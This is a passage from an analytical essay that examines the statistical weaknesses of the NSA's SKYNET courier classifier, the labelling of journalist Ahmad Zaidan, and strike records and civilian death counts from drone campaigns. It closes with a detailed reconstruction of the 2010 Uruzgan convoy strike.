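| 0.18% | about 99,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | about 4,400 | 1% | 10% |

If there are 100 couriers, the better random forest finds 50 of them and flags 4,400 other phones. For half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers, the false alarm rate would have to fall by a further factor of almost 90, to less than one in a million.

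A list that is 1% couriers could still greatly help an agency decide which phones to look at next, provided that the agency treated the other 99% as innocent until it learned more. Choosing phones at random from the whole pool would find a courier about once in 550,000 tries, so the forest would have improved the odds about 6,000-fold. But a 1% chance that someone is a courier would be indefensible as grounds for killing them.

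If a system checks enough features, some innocent people will match a courier's profile on many of them by chance. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives an example in which a system checks 1,000 attributes and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching on each. The average innocent person matches on five. If the system flags only people with at least 15 matches, it will still flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocents. The figure does not apply to SKYNET, because a random forest does not simply count matches, but using many features does not by itself prevent a system from flagging innocent people.

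Civilian screening has the same problem, though an innocent passenger at an airport at least has a chance to answer questions. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) examines the European Union's system for searching airline passenger data and criticises the EU's top court for failing to address the base-rate problem when it ruled on that system.

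The 99,000 and 4,400 figures apply only if the NSA flagged everyone above the 50% threshold, which it may never have done. No slide shows its analysts doing this. They reported on the top 100 and top 500 selectors, and a list of 500 can contain at most 500 false alarms.

But a list of 500 would probably miss most couriers. In the test, a courier ranked first would have added 1/7 to the mean reciprocal rank, and each forest's total score was below 1/7. So every held-out courier ranked below at least one of the 100,000 random selectors. One selector in 100,000 corresponds to about 550 in the full pool, enough to push a courier out of the top 500. Extrapolating from one or two selectors is very rough, but the test gives no reason to think the top 500 contained many couriers.

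### How much seven couriers can establish

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, reviewed the slides for the technology site Ars Technica in 2016. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his objection that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on. He added that if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing, its assessment of the model was "completely bullshit".

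Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) took this to mean that the agency had apparently not tested the model on new data. That is wrong about the couriers, since the analysts held each pair out of training before trying to find it, but it may be right about everyone else. The analysts used 100,000 random selectors to train the forest to tell couriers from other Pakistanis, and they did not state whether they measured false alarms on a different 100,000. If they reused the same people, the forest had already been trained to classify those phones as innocent, and the published false alarm rates are too low, perhaps by a lot.

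Ball's point about the number of couriers holds either way. With seven couriers, the 50% miss rate presumably means that the forest found about four. A hit rate of 4 in 7 has a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, of roughly 18% to 90%, so the forest might find nearly all couriers or fewer than one in five.

Even that range is too narrow if the seven pairs were not independent. If one man owned two of the phones, or two couriers travelled together, holding out one phone left a near copy of it in the training data. The selectors from intelligence reports could have caused the same problem, since a report about a known courier may well list his other numbers.

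The false alarm rate is based on slightly more data, but 0.008% of 100,000 selectors is still only 8. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0035% to 0.016%, or roughly 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms among 55 million selectors. Some of the eight might also have been real couriers, because the analysts assumed that nobody in the random sample was one. If the pool contained 1,000 couriers, a sample of 100,000 would include about two.

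The classifier's precision is low even allowing for these large uncertainties. At the best end of both ranges, with a 90% hit rate and only 1,900 false alarms, most flagged phones would belong to people who were not couriers unless al-Qaeda's leaders had more than about 2,000 couriers.

In comments to SC Magazine, Ball called random forests a good algorithm and blamed insufficient, unrepresentative training data and inadequate validation. Unrepresentative data is harder to fix than a small sample. The known couriers were those whose phones the NSA had identified, so the sample would exclude a more careful courier who left his phone at home or borrowed a different one for each trip. The 50% miss rate therefore applies, at best, to couriers who resemble those in the sample. Adding seventy more couriers of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this bias.

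### Training and testing on unverified labels

The added training data had a different weakness. Nobody had confirmed that the new selectors belonged to couriers, and the slides describe no step for checking this. An intelligence report containing the word "courier" may also mention the courier's landlord, the people he phoned, or a man whom analysts suspected and later cleared.

The filter for "interesting" travel made this worse. Suppose 200 numbers appear in the reports, and 50 of them belong to people who travel the way analysts expect couriers to. A forest trained on those 50 learns what analysts find interesting. If some real couriers travel differently, the filter removes them, and the forest learns to overlook people like them.

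The analysts then judged the forest by how many of its top-ranked selectors were already tasked. They found 6 in the top 100 and 21 in the top 500, and wrote that the 21 led them to believe they were "on the right track". They calculated that a random list of 100 would contain 0.13 tasked selectors, so 6 was a 46-fold improvement.

That improvement was not luck. The claim for the earlier forest is much weaker, because its sevenfold improvement rested on a single tasked selector in the top 100, and a random list of 100 would contain at least one about 12% of the time. But its top 500 contained five tasked selectors, far more than chance would produce, so the forests had clearly learned something about the people the NSA monitors.

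The NSA monitored people for many reasons, so a tasked selector did not necessarily belong to a courier. A rate of 0.13 in 100, if it applies to the whole pool, implies about 70,000 tasked selectors, far more than any plausible number of couriers. The Intercept found that the visible part of the list of top hits included members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". Six of the top 100 selectors were tasked, but the true precision could be lower than 6%, because some of the six probably did not belong to couriers, or higher, because some of the other 94 might have.

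The measure is also circular. If an analyst puts a phone under surveillance because it travels regularly between Peshawar and Lahore, and a classifier trained on such travel then ranks that phone highly, the two agree because both relied on the same travel pattern. They would agree even if that pattern were useless for identifying couriers.

The first forest's results suggest that the analysts did not give the forest credit for finding its own training examples, many of which were probably tasked already. A random forest usually gives very high scores to the examples it learned from, and the seven known couriers were surely under surveillance, yet only one tasked selector appeared in the first forest's top 100. The analysts had probably removed the seven before counting, and they may have done the same with the selectors from reports.

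The measure becomes more circular if an agency acts on the scores. If the NSA had tasked 50 more of the phones in its top 100 because their travel patterns looked interesting, the same measure would have risen from 6 to 56 without anyone learning whether any of them belonged to a courier. The slides describe "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns" as a discovery, but they do not report what anyone later learned about these people.

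To break the loop, the agency could have taken a random sample of high-scoring phones that it did not yet monitor and investigated their owners by other means, such as informants or recorded calls. It also needed a sample of lower-scoring phones to find out whom the classifier missed. The analysts called their findings preliminary and wrote that the number of tasked selectors was "hopefully indicative" of good performance outside the test.

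### Ahmad Zaidan

As an example of the forest's results, the analysts showed the highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. They attributed it to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, with the qualifier "PROB". Their slide included his photograph and a number from the US government's database of suspected terrorists. On it, they described him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and as an Al Jazeera employee.

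Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He was a well-known reporter who had interviewed bin Laden several times and covered the wedding of bin Laden's son. Peter Bergen, CNN's national security analyst, who had also interviewed bin Laden in 1997, called him "a first class journalist" and said that by this standard any journalist who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect.

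Zaidan's work as a journalist could easily have made his phone look like a courier's. He travelled to meet militants and spoke to people who knew them. Al-Qaeda also used him to reach the public. In 2002 a man handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice, and in 2004 someone left another tape at his office gate. A courier who delivers a tape and the journalist who receives it may look much the same in phone records. The forest may well have correctly matched the behaviour of Zaidan's phone to that of couriers' phones, and the mistake would then lie in concluding that he was a courier.

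Zaidan was under suspicion before the classifier flagged him. He already had a number in the terrorism database, so the government must have had an earlier file on him. Neither the NSA nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would explain the basis for that file, so outsiders cannot rule out that it held more than his contacts. The public evidence favours Zaidan. In letters found after his death, bin Laden discussed Zaidan's planned documentary and told his deputies to offer any further input only indirectly. He did not want Zaidan to interview his family, and he worried that the Americans might hide a tracking chip in Zaidan's belongings. He would have needed such precautions less with a member of his own organisation.

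If Zaidan's account is true, his case shows how two errors can seem to confirm each other. He was on the watch list as a member of al-Qaeda, so his high score looked like a success for the classifier. An analyst who saw the score could then take it as further evidence that the watch list was right. The NSA's own test would not have revealed either error, because it had no category for people wrongly placed on the watch list.

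A false label can do harm even if no strike follows. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) warned that treating normal reporting as evidence of terrorism could deter journalists in Pakistan, who routinely interview militants. Zaidan says Syrian state television had already called him a member of al-Qaeda in 2012, after he reported from a rebel stronghold in Syria. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he said someone else might now attack him and let the United States take the blame.

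### Whether the scores led to strikes

Ars Technica went further than Ball's statistical criticism and suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. The figure of 99,000 false alarms, which other outlets repeated, made this sound plausible. But that figure is the number of selectors that would have passed a test threshold, and someone wrongly flagged by a computer has not necessarily been watched any further, let alone killed.

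The timing also counts against the claim. Popular Science put the number of people killed by US drones in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994. If SKYNET had caused thousands of innocent deaths, it would have to account for a very large share of that total. But the campaign peaked in 2009 and 2010, and the random forests for finding couriers were still an experiment in June 2012.

No published document connects a SKYNET score to a strike. Martin Robbins similarly questioned in The Guardian whether and how anyone had used the program's output for targeting. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* credits him with this point and considers it unlikely that the program selected targets by itself. It says phone analysis was much more likely to be one of several sources available to the analysts, drone operators and commanders who made the decisions.

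Zaidan sued President Trump and several agencies, arguing that his SKYNET score had put him on a list of people the government intended to kill. In June 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that he lacked standing because he had not plausibly shown an injury that a court could address. The judge called the step from SKYNET to a kill list "mere speculation" and noted that Zaidan had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom a drone had struck. The court was testing only whether his complaint alleged enough and did not examine the agencies' secret records, so the ruling confirms that he could point to no public evidence of a link but does not rule out a secret one.

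People who believe there was a link often quote Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, who said, "We kill people based on metadata." Metadata means records about a communication, such as who called whom, when and from where, but not what anyone said. Hayden made the remark in a debate with the law professor David Cole at Johns Hopkins University. Jeffery (2014) reported on the debate that April in the student newspaper article *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security*.

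Cole had just quoted Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, as saying that with enough metadata "you don't really need content", according to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*. Hayden agreed, made his remark about killing, and immediately added, "But that's not what we do with this metadata." ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) took "this metadata" to mean the phone records the NSA collected inside the United States.

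Because Hayden had run both the NSA and the CIA, his remark is good evidence that phone records contributed to lethal strikes abroad. It is weak evidence that SKYNET's random forests did, since he left the CIA in 2009, three years before the courier test, and strikes can depend on metadata without any machine learning, as when a drone crew locates a named man by his SIM card.

A score could still have affected a strike without choosing the target. A high rank might lead the NSA to monitor a phone, the monitoring might reveal that its owner had met a known militant, and a drone might then follow him. An analyst could by then have a thick file on him and no reason to remember that it began with a list on which perhaps one name in 100 was correct. If the meeting was innocent, the file would contain very little evidence that he was a militant, despite its size. Just Security's analysis raises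 a related concern, that agencies invest far more in tools for identifying targets than in tools for verifying that someone is a civilian.

The best evidence of a safeguard is a slide in the travel presentation that calls for a "human in the loop" to analyse the software's reports and to "evaluate, add value, prioritize". Another slide tells analysts to examine common routes and meeting places, look for shared contacts and handsets, and then repeat the procedure with any new selectors they find. They would have done most of this checking with the same kind of phone records that the software had used, so it was hardly independent. The instructions are also mostly about finding more suspects, and neither presentation records how many selectors the analysts reviewed and cleared.

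## Strike records and death counts as measures of error

The NSA's analysts measured a classifier's errors, but nobody has shown that the classifier led to a death. Leaked records and outside counts of actual strikes give a fair idea of how many people died, but the people who compiled them often did not know who the dead were, so errors are hard to measure.

### Operation Haymaker

In 2012 and early 2013, US special operations forces hunted Taliban and al-Qaeda members in the northeastern Afghan provinces of Kunar and Nuristan, in a campaign called Operation Haymaker. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* reported the campaign's results from slides leaked by a source in the intelligence community.

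Haymaker's airstrikes were personality strikes. The source said every mission began as a search for a particular person. If the military killed or captured that person, it recorded a "jackpot". It labelled the other people it killed "EKIA", short for "enemy killed in action".

During five months of 2012, 27 airstrikes killed 155 people and produced 19 jackpots. Those three numbers yield very different scores:

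| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes that got their target | 19 of 27 | 70% |
| Intended targets among the dead | 19 of 155 | 12% |
| The same, if the 155 do not include the jackpots | 19 of 174 | 11% |
| Deaths per strike | 155 / 27 | 5.7 |

Only the 70% appears on the slides. It is jackpots divided by operations, so it would be the same whether each strike had killed one person or twenty. The 12% is jackpots divided by deaths, which is valid only if the 155 deaths include the 19 jackpots, leaving 136 others. The slides do not make clear whether they do.

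Over the full 14 months on record, airstrikes killed 219 people, of whom about 35, or 16%, were "jackpots", meaning intended targets. In the nine months outside the five-month period, jackpots made up roughly 16 of 64 deaths, or 25%, so the 12% figure comes from a period when strikes were less selective than in the rest of the campaign.

Neither the 70% nor the 12% is a misidentification rate. If a missile kills a Taliban commander and five bodyguards, the military records one jackpot and five EKIA, and it has misidentified nobody. It would record the same if the five were cousins who came to dinner. The five-month record would be the same whether all 136 others were fighters or none were. The eight strikes without a jackpot are just as hard to interpret, since the target may have escaped or the crew may have killed a man they mistook for him.

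Even a jackpot could be doubtful. In October 2012, officers requested a strike on Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander, and rated their confidence between 9 and 10 out of 10. A drone crew watched a man outside a compound where Munib was known to sleep, matched him to a phone signal linked to Munib, and killed him. The strike summary listed one enemy killed and the jackpot as "pending". Five days later, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib in an operation the day before. Either NATO misdescribed the drone strike, or the crew had killed someone else and the military had already counted him as an enemy.

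The success rate also made airstrikes look better than raids. In the same five months, 27 ground raids produced 13 jackpots, a rate of 48%. But the raids killed only two people and captured 61. Soldiers can question a captive and release him if he turns out to be a farmer, so a raid gives the military a chance to discover its mistake and partly undo it.

Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military, told The Intercept that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times as likely to kill civilians as strikes by conventional aircraft. The difference may partly reflect the missions, because crews hunting a man in a village face a harder task than crews bombing a ridge in a firefight. It still counts against the assumption that long surveillance makes drone strikes safer.

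### Enemies unless proven otherwise

According to the source, the military labelled a dead man an enemy killed in action (EKIA) unless it had evidence that he was not of military age or not an enemy fighter. The source considered the resulting figures worthless as a record of civilian harm. The leaked documents mention civilian casualties only once, in a summary of more than 2,000 special operations missions across Afghanistan between September 2011 and September 2012. The summary lists 14 civilian casualty "events". The source, who had reviewed after-action reports, said he knew the true number was much higher.

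The CIA's practice of counting military-age men as combatants, which Becker and Shane reported in May 2012, was much the same, since only intelligence gathered after their deaths could clear them. Officials defended this as common sense. One said al-Qaeda was too paranoid to let innocent neighbours ride along in trucks full of guns and bombs. This argument is reasonable for a truck of armed men heading for the border, but much weaker for a house, a market or a village meeting.

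A rule for classifying the unidentified dead has more effect on the count when investigators learn less about who was killed. Suppose a strike kills six fighters and four farmers, and investigators identify only one fighter and one farmer. If they presume the other eight were fighters, they report one civilian death instead of four. If they presume the eight were civilians, they report nine. With no investigation, the two presumptions would produce counts of zero and ten.

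A senior official told Becker and Shane that the number of civilians killed by strikes in Pakistan under Obama was in the "single digits". Three former senior intelligence officials did not believe it. Another official, who had taken complaints about the CIA's accounting to the White House, said of the agency, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in June 2011 that there had been no collateral deaths for about a year. Asked about this in April 2012, he said he had meant that "we had no information about a single civilian" being killed. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that this was a much lower standard, since an agency won't have information about civilian deaths if it doesn't look for it. The campaign group Reprieve noted that the CIA's own leaked records listed at least one civilian casualty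 in April 2011.

The government later denied using the rule. In July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published its first official death count, the *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). In a footnote, ODNI rejected the idea that all military-age males near a target count as combatants. This does not strictly contradict Becker and Shane, because the rule they described allowed exceptions. But ODNI also stated that its non-combatant figures include people for whom there was "an insufficient basis" to judge that they were combatants, which reverses the presumption. ODNI added that review methods had "evolved over time", but it did not explain whether anyone had retroactively applied the new presumption to the strikes of 2010 and 2011, the two years with the most strikes in Pakistan.

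### What the military could see in Yemen and Somalia

A presumption matters less if investigators can identify most of the dead. A secret Pentagon study suggests that in Yemen and Somalia they often could not. A task force on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance examined the operations JSOC carried out there between January 2011 and June 2012. The Intercept published the full version, dated February 2013, as *Small Footprint Operations 2/13* (2015). A summary was dated May 2013.

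The team found that 57% of the references in JSOC's files on its targets came from signals intelligence, meaning intercepted phone calls and other electronic communications. Foreign partners often supplied these intercepts. Almost all the other references came from human sources, mainly the CIA's. In Iraq and Afghanistan, by contrast, captured documents and interrogations had provided most of the names, locations and phone numbers.

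The intercepts were also scarce in Somalia and Yemen. According to The Intercept's *Firing Blind*, which cites the study's charts, the military received 160 reports a month from mobile phone data in Somalia and 50 in Yemen, compared with about 8,900 in Afghanistan. Michael Flynn, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2012 to 2014, told The Intercept that signals intelligence was easy to fool and needed checking against other sources, because "what you really intercepted was the phone".

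Foreign partners could supply some of the missing information, but they had interests of their own. In 2011, US officials told the Wall Street Journal that the US had killed a local governor in Yemen because Yemeni officials had not warned them he was at a gathering of al-Qaeda figures. "We think we got played," one of them said. The Yemeni government disputed the account.

Aircraft were also in short supply. The military measures coverage in orbits, where one orbit means watching a place around the clock. Yemen had an average of 2.9 orbits, spread over three or more areas, against an approved requirement of six. Somalia had 0.9 against a requirement of three. Targets in Yemen were typically about 500 km from the base in Djibouti, and those in Somalia could be over 1,000 km away, so aircraft spent about half their flying time getting there and back. When commanders gathered aircraft over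 one man before a strike, they lost sight of others. After such a "blink", according to The Intercept's *Small Footprint Operations 5/13* (2015), they had to start finding and confirming the target again.

The study does not show that JSOC often killed the wrong people. The rules required "near certainty" that the target was present, based on two forms of intelligence with nothing contradicting them. The team found that hunts failed mostly because JSOC could not positively identify its man or keep him identified. If crews held their fire in those cases, the poor coverage raised the miss rate, not the false alarm rate. On January 12, 2012, for instance, a crew followed a vehicle carrying a target code-named Peckham but did not strike. Nine days later, watchers saw an adult with "heavy strides and slight limp", followed his vehicle and matched him to a signal before the missile killed him.

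Scarce evidence made it harder to learn from the strikes that went ahead. Three-quarters of operations ended in a kill, which left no prisoner to question and usually nobody on the ground to collect phones or papers. The study's case histories also use the label EKIA (enemy killed in action). The record of an April 2012 strike in Yemen listed two EKIA, although the strike only wounded its target, code-named Rhodes.

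The study was meant to explain why operations were so slow, and The Intercept noted that it said little about the risk of killing the wrong person. The military was then arguing for more drones and bases, which was also a reason for the study to stress shortages. The figures on orbits and distances are probably reliable because they come from flight logs, but the study is not an audit of who died.

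### Four counts of the same campaign

ODNI's 2016 count covers strikes from January 20, 2009 to December 31, 2015 outside "areas of active hostilities", a term that then covered Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It therefore excludes people killed in Haymaker. ODNI counted 473 strikes, with 2,372 to 2,581 combatant deaths and 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths. It did not break the figures down by country, year or strike.

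Three outside groups also kept counts. Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016) gives that publication's totals for the same dates, but only for Pakistan and Yemen. Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) lists yearly figures from New America, a Washington think tank. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016) reports the largest civilian toll.

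To make the counts comparable, the last column divides each group's civilian deaths by the government's total of 2,436 to 2,697 dead:

| Source | Strikes | Civilians killed | Civilian share of the dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 473 | 64–116 | 2.4–4.7% |
| Long War Journal | 471 | 207 | about 8% |
| New America | 486 | 216–254 | 8–10% |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | not given | 380–801 | 14–33% |

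With the Bureau's own minimum of 2,753 dead as the divisor, its range would be 14% to 29%.

These shares are not misidentification rates either, because they include bystanders killed beside correctly identified targets and leave out civilians who were mistaken for militants and are still counted as militants. The counts also combine signature strikes with personality strikes, so they cannot show which method was worse.

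All three outside groups relied heavily on news reports. According to Lawfare, New America collected data on media reports of deaths, not strictly on deaths. The Long War Journal used the Pakistani press, wire services and its own reporting, and its *US airstrikes in the Long War* warned that exact casualty numbers were hard to determine in areas that militants controlled. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism also used court papers, leaked documents, the work of human rights groups and its own field investigations. Its *Our methodology* says that it left out the casualty figures of one Pakistani newspaper that it did not consider credible.

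In *Counting Drone Strike Deaths*, Grut and Shah (2012) of Columbia Law School showed how much these choices matter. They recounted the civilian deaths from the 2011 strikes in Pakistan, using the press reports that the three groups had cited, and found reports of 72 to 155. The Bureau had counted 68 to 157, the Long War Journal 30, and New America 3 to 9. Grut and Shah traced the differences to the number of reports each group read, the Bureau's use of sources outside the media, and the other two groups' failure in some cases to update a strike's toll when later reports changed it. The groups had also ignored some figures in articles they listed. By June 2016, New America had raised its figure for 2011 to between 49 and 63.

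Grut and Shah did not present their own number as the true one. Many of the articles relied on anonymous Pakistani officials, and there was no common definition of "militant". But they found names for 52 of the civilians, which makes those deaths hard to dismiss as rumour.

### Definitions, presumptions and missing evidence

Part of the gap between the government's death counts and those of outside groups could come from how they define their terms. Common Dreams (2016) noted that ODNI left unclear whether "non-combatant" meant the same as "civilian" in international law. ODNI excluded from the term anyone who belonged to a warring party, anyone taking a direct part in hostilities and anyone "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense". To judge membership, its analysts could consider whether a man's work for the group resembled that of a country's soldiers. Since armies employ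 cooks, a Taliban cook might count as a combatant under this test. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, had this worry about the reports of dead insurgents he read: "They could be insurgents, they could be cooks."

Yet this probably explains little of the gap, because the outside groups used a broad definition too. Journalists and Pakistani officials called Taliban members "militants" without asking whether they had a combat role. The groups mostly accepted that label from press reports, so they would often have counted the cook as a militant too.

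Assumptions about unidentified people can make a larger difference. In late 2009, Long War Journal's *Low civilian casualties in US air campaign in Pakistan* relayed three estimates of civilian deaths: 250 from New America, 94 from its own count and about 20 from a US official. Jamestown Foundation's *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA’s Predator Drone Campaign* partly explains the gap. Its researchers found 16.5 suspected militants killed for every civilian, or about 6% civilians, while New America's researchers had put the civilian share at about a third. New America had apparently counted people as civilians unless they were clearly reported as militants. Jamestown's researchers left such people out when the evidence was too thin to decide.

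The government's figures are sensitive to the same choice, and a modest error rate could raise its count of civilian deaths to the levels others reported. If 4% of the people it called combatants were civilians, its upper figure would rise from 116 to about 210, matching the Long War Journal's count. An error rate of 11% would raise it to the Bureau's minimum of 380.

Another possibility besides relabelling is that the government correctly labelled every body it knew of but missed about 300 civilians. The Bureau's minimum for civilian deaths is 316 higher than the government's, and its minimum for all deaths is 317 higher. The two differences are probably this close by coincidence, but they are consistent with that explanation.

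Two strikes illustrate the two possibilities. In December 2009, US cruise missiles hit a camp in Yemen and killed 41 civilians, including 22 children, whom no definition of "combatant" covers. According to the Bureau, a leaked diplomatic cable shows that the US government did not know of the civilian toll when General David Petraeus discussed the strike with Yemen's president. At Datta Khel in 2011, by contrast, the dispute was over who the dead were, and US officials maintained that they were militants. Chris Woods, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, argued that the official count appears to leave out both strikes, and that together they killed more civilians than the government admitted for all seven years. Their combined toll of at least 76 exceeds the government's lower figure of 64, but not its upper figure of 116. If the government did omit them, they account for about half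 of the difference between its lower figure and New America's, and a quarter of the difference between its lower figure and the Bureau's.

ODNI's explanation was that the government had video, informants and intercepts that outsiders lacked, and that militants planted false reports in the local press. Both points are persuasive, especially for Pakistan, where the CIA had many informants. They are less persuasive for Yemen and Somalia, where the Pentagon's own study found that intelligence was scarce.

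Where investigators reached the scene, they often found more civilian deaths than the first reports had. The Associated Press sent reporters to the sites of ten strikes in Pakistan and concluded in 2012 that the strikes had killed 138 militants and 56 civilians, so 29% of the dead were civilians. In *Report Claims No Pakistani Civilian Deaths from Drones in 2012* (Inter Press Service, 2012), Woods said that in a fifth of these strikes the reporters had found civilian deaths nobody knew about. Ten strikes may not be typical of several hundred, but a US raid in Yemen in January 2017 followed the same pattern. The responsible general apologised for 4 to 12 civilian deaths, while internal estimates put the number at 16 or more and researchers who visited the village counted 25, according to Airwars. All three sources accepted that civilians had died, so the legal definition cannot have caused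 much of the difference.

The evidence therefore suggests that the gap comes mainly from missing information and from what officials assumed when they had none, though nobody can say how much each contributed. By July 2016 the Bureau had names for 213 civilians killed in Pakistan under Obama, almost twice the government's upper figure for all countries combined. The government could dispute individual names, but it has published nothing to compare them with. The Long War Journal, whose count was the closest to the official one, thought that either side might be right and that only data on each strike could settle the question.

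## Investigations of single strikes that hit the wrong people

For a few strikes, official inquiries, journalists and researchers have gone beyond a death count and worked out much of what the attackers saw, what they concluded from it and what they overlooked. Five such cases from Afghanistan and Pakistan between 2010 and 2021 show how people could watch a target closely and still be wrong about who was there.

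These five investigations cannot show how often strikes hit the wrong people. All five became public because something had gone wrong, and they could have come from a hundred strikes or from ten thousand. Estimating a rate requires a review of many strikes, such as the military's own casualty assessments. The five are also an unusual sample of errors, because the dead included small children, tribal elders and two Western hostages, whose deaths were hard to explain away. The death of a farmer alone on a road at night would be much less likely to lead to an inquiry.

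### Uruzgan, February 2010

At 2:45 a.m. on February 21, 2010, US special forces took off by helicopter to search Khod, a village in the southern Afghan province of Uruzgan, according to the geographer Derek Gregory's essay *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020). Before dawn, aircrews spotted vehicles on a dirt road about 5 km to the north. Three vehicles eventually travelled together, carrying more than 30 people, all civilians. Most were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had massacred in the 1990s, and they were travelling as a group for safety. Some were going to look for work, and others to see a doctor or return to university.

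A crew in Nevada watched them through the camera of a Predator drone. Video analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same pictures and typed what they saw into a chat room. The crew then radioed reports to an air controller who was with the special forces commander in Khod. The screeners could not contact the commander, and he could not see the video. His team had gone out without the laptop that would have shown it (Gregory 2017, *Eyes in the Sky*).

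The commander had good reason to be suspicious at first. His team had intercepted insurgents' radio calls for fighters to gather, and Afghan soldiers with him said they had seen vehicles come down that way before to reinforce the village. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, in which Gregory works through the Army's investigation file, shows how this suspicion shaped the way the drone crew interpreted what they saw. The crew took cold spots on the travellers' chests in the infrared picture for weapons wrapped in their clothes. When the men got out without rifles, the crew supposed that they had left them in the vehicles. When the group stopped for the dawn prayer at 6:17, the camera operator said "that's what they do", taking the prayer as a sign that they were Taliban.

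Like the crew, the lead screener saw such prayers as a prelude to an attack, which she told investigators she had learned in training. She later doubted that the convoy was attacking anyone. At least two of the travellers were armed, though a military lawyer who watched the video said that everybody in Afghanistan has a weapon.

The vehicles first headed south, towards Khod. The convoy turned west along a ridge after two US jets flew over, and the crew and the air controller wondered whether it was fleeing or circling round to attack from the side. An investigator later asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, and he replied that it could have "travelled north".

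The screeners' doubts became weaker, or vanished, on their way to Khod:

| Time | What the screeners wrote | What the pilot told the ground team |
|---|---|---|
| 5:34 | A "possible weapon" | A "possible weapon", perhaps a rifle |
| 5:36–5:38 | One child, then "two children" | "Two possible children" |
| 7:10 | The vehicles were "evading the area" and "too far away" to be flanking | Nothing about the screeners' view |

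The pilot told investigators that when a screener reported something and the crew was not sure of it, the crew would call it "possible." The commander therefore could not know that the screeners, whose job was to study the video, had reported children without that qualification. A sergeant who read the chat log to the inquiry later maintained that every call had been only a "possible" one, but the messages he had read out about children did not include the word.

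At 7:38 the pilot reported 21 military-age men, no women and two possible children. Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) quotes the exchange that followed. The ground team asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers, and the camera operator and pilot said early teens without consulting the screeners. The screeners then agreed and reduced the count to one adolescent, which helped to weaken their own warning. In fact the vehicles carried women and several young children. Gregory names Suhrab, about five, who lost a leg, and his brother Morteza, four, and sister Sima, seven, who both died. The commander told the inquiry that if he had known young children were present, he would have asked for helicopters to stop the convoy so his side could find out who was in it.

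The Air Force later defended the pilot's silence about the 7:10 message. Its investigation concluded that he had acted responsibly by reporting the vehicles' position and direction and leaving the commander to judge whether they were flanking. But the commander made that judgment without knowing that the screeners, who were plotting the vehicles' route on a digital map, thought the convoy was leaving.

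More people could have corrected the mistake. A special forces command post in Kandahar had the drone video on a giant screen, but its senior officers slept through the night, and the captain in charge had been in the job for three weeks. Around 8 a.m. his replacement sent for the military lawyer, Brad Cowan. Cowan learned that the vehicles were 12.8 km from the troops and advised that he saw no hostile act or hostile intent. The officers there agreed to use helicopters to stop the vehicles so that the occupants could be questioned. At a higher command post in Bagram, Colonel Gus Benton looked at the same video but missed the icon that showed the convoy's direction. He believed it was still approaching Khod and pressed for a strike.

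In *Angry Eyes (2)*, Gregory found from the officers' testimony that nobody told the commander in Khod about the plan to stop the convoy. By then the commander had received new intelligence about a second group of fighters to the south and believed the enemy was surrounding him. At about 8:45, on his orders, two Kiowa helicopters attacked the vehicles with missiles and rockets. They stopped when a crew saw brightly coloured clothes, which suggested women and children.

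The attack killed between 16 and 23 people and injured 12. The Army's investigators wrote that the strike was too violent to allow an exact count, and the Army paid compensation for 23 deaths. The attackers discovered the error, first from the air and then on the ground, but the two command posts took 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, found that the drone crew had ignored or played down any sign that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed the command posts for failing to give the commander proper analysis. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) records that General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander, reprimanded four officers and admonished two others.

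The public knows this strike in unusual detail because the Army interviewed nearly everyone involved and released much of the file. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) also contains the crews' conversations, which the Los Angeles Times obtained with a freedom of information request.

### Takhar, September 2010

Seven months later, in the northern province of Takhar, US special forces killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. They had wrongly concluded from phone data that he and another man were the same person. In *The Takhar attack*, a report for the research organisation Afghanistan Analysts Network, Kate Clark exposed the error and detailed the intelligence failures behind it.

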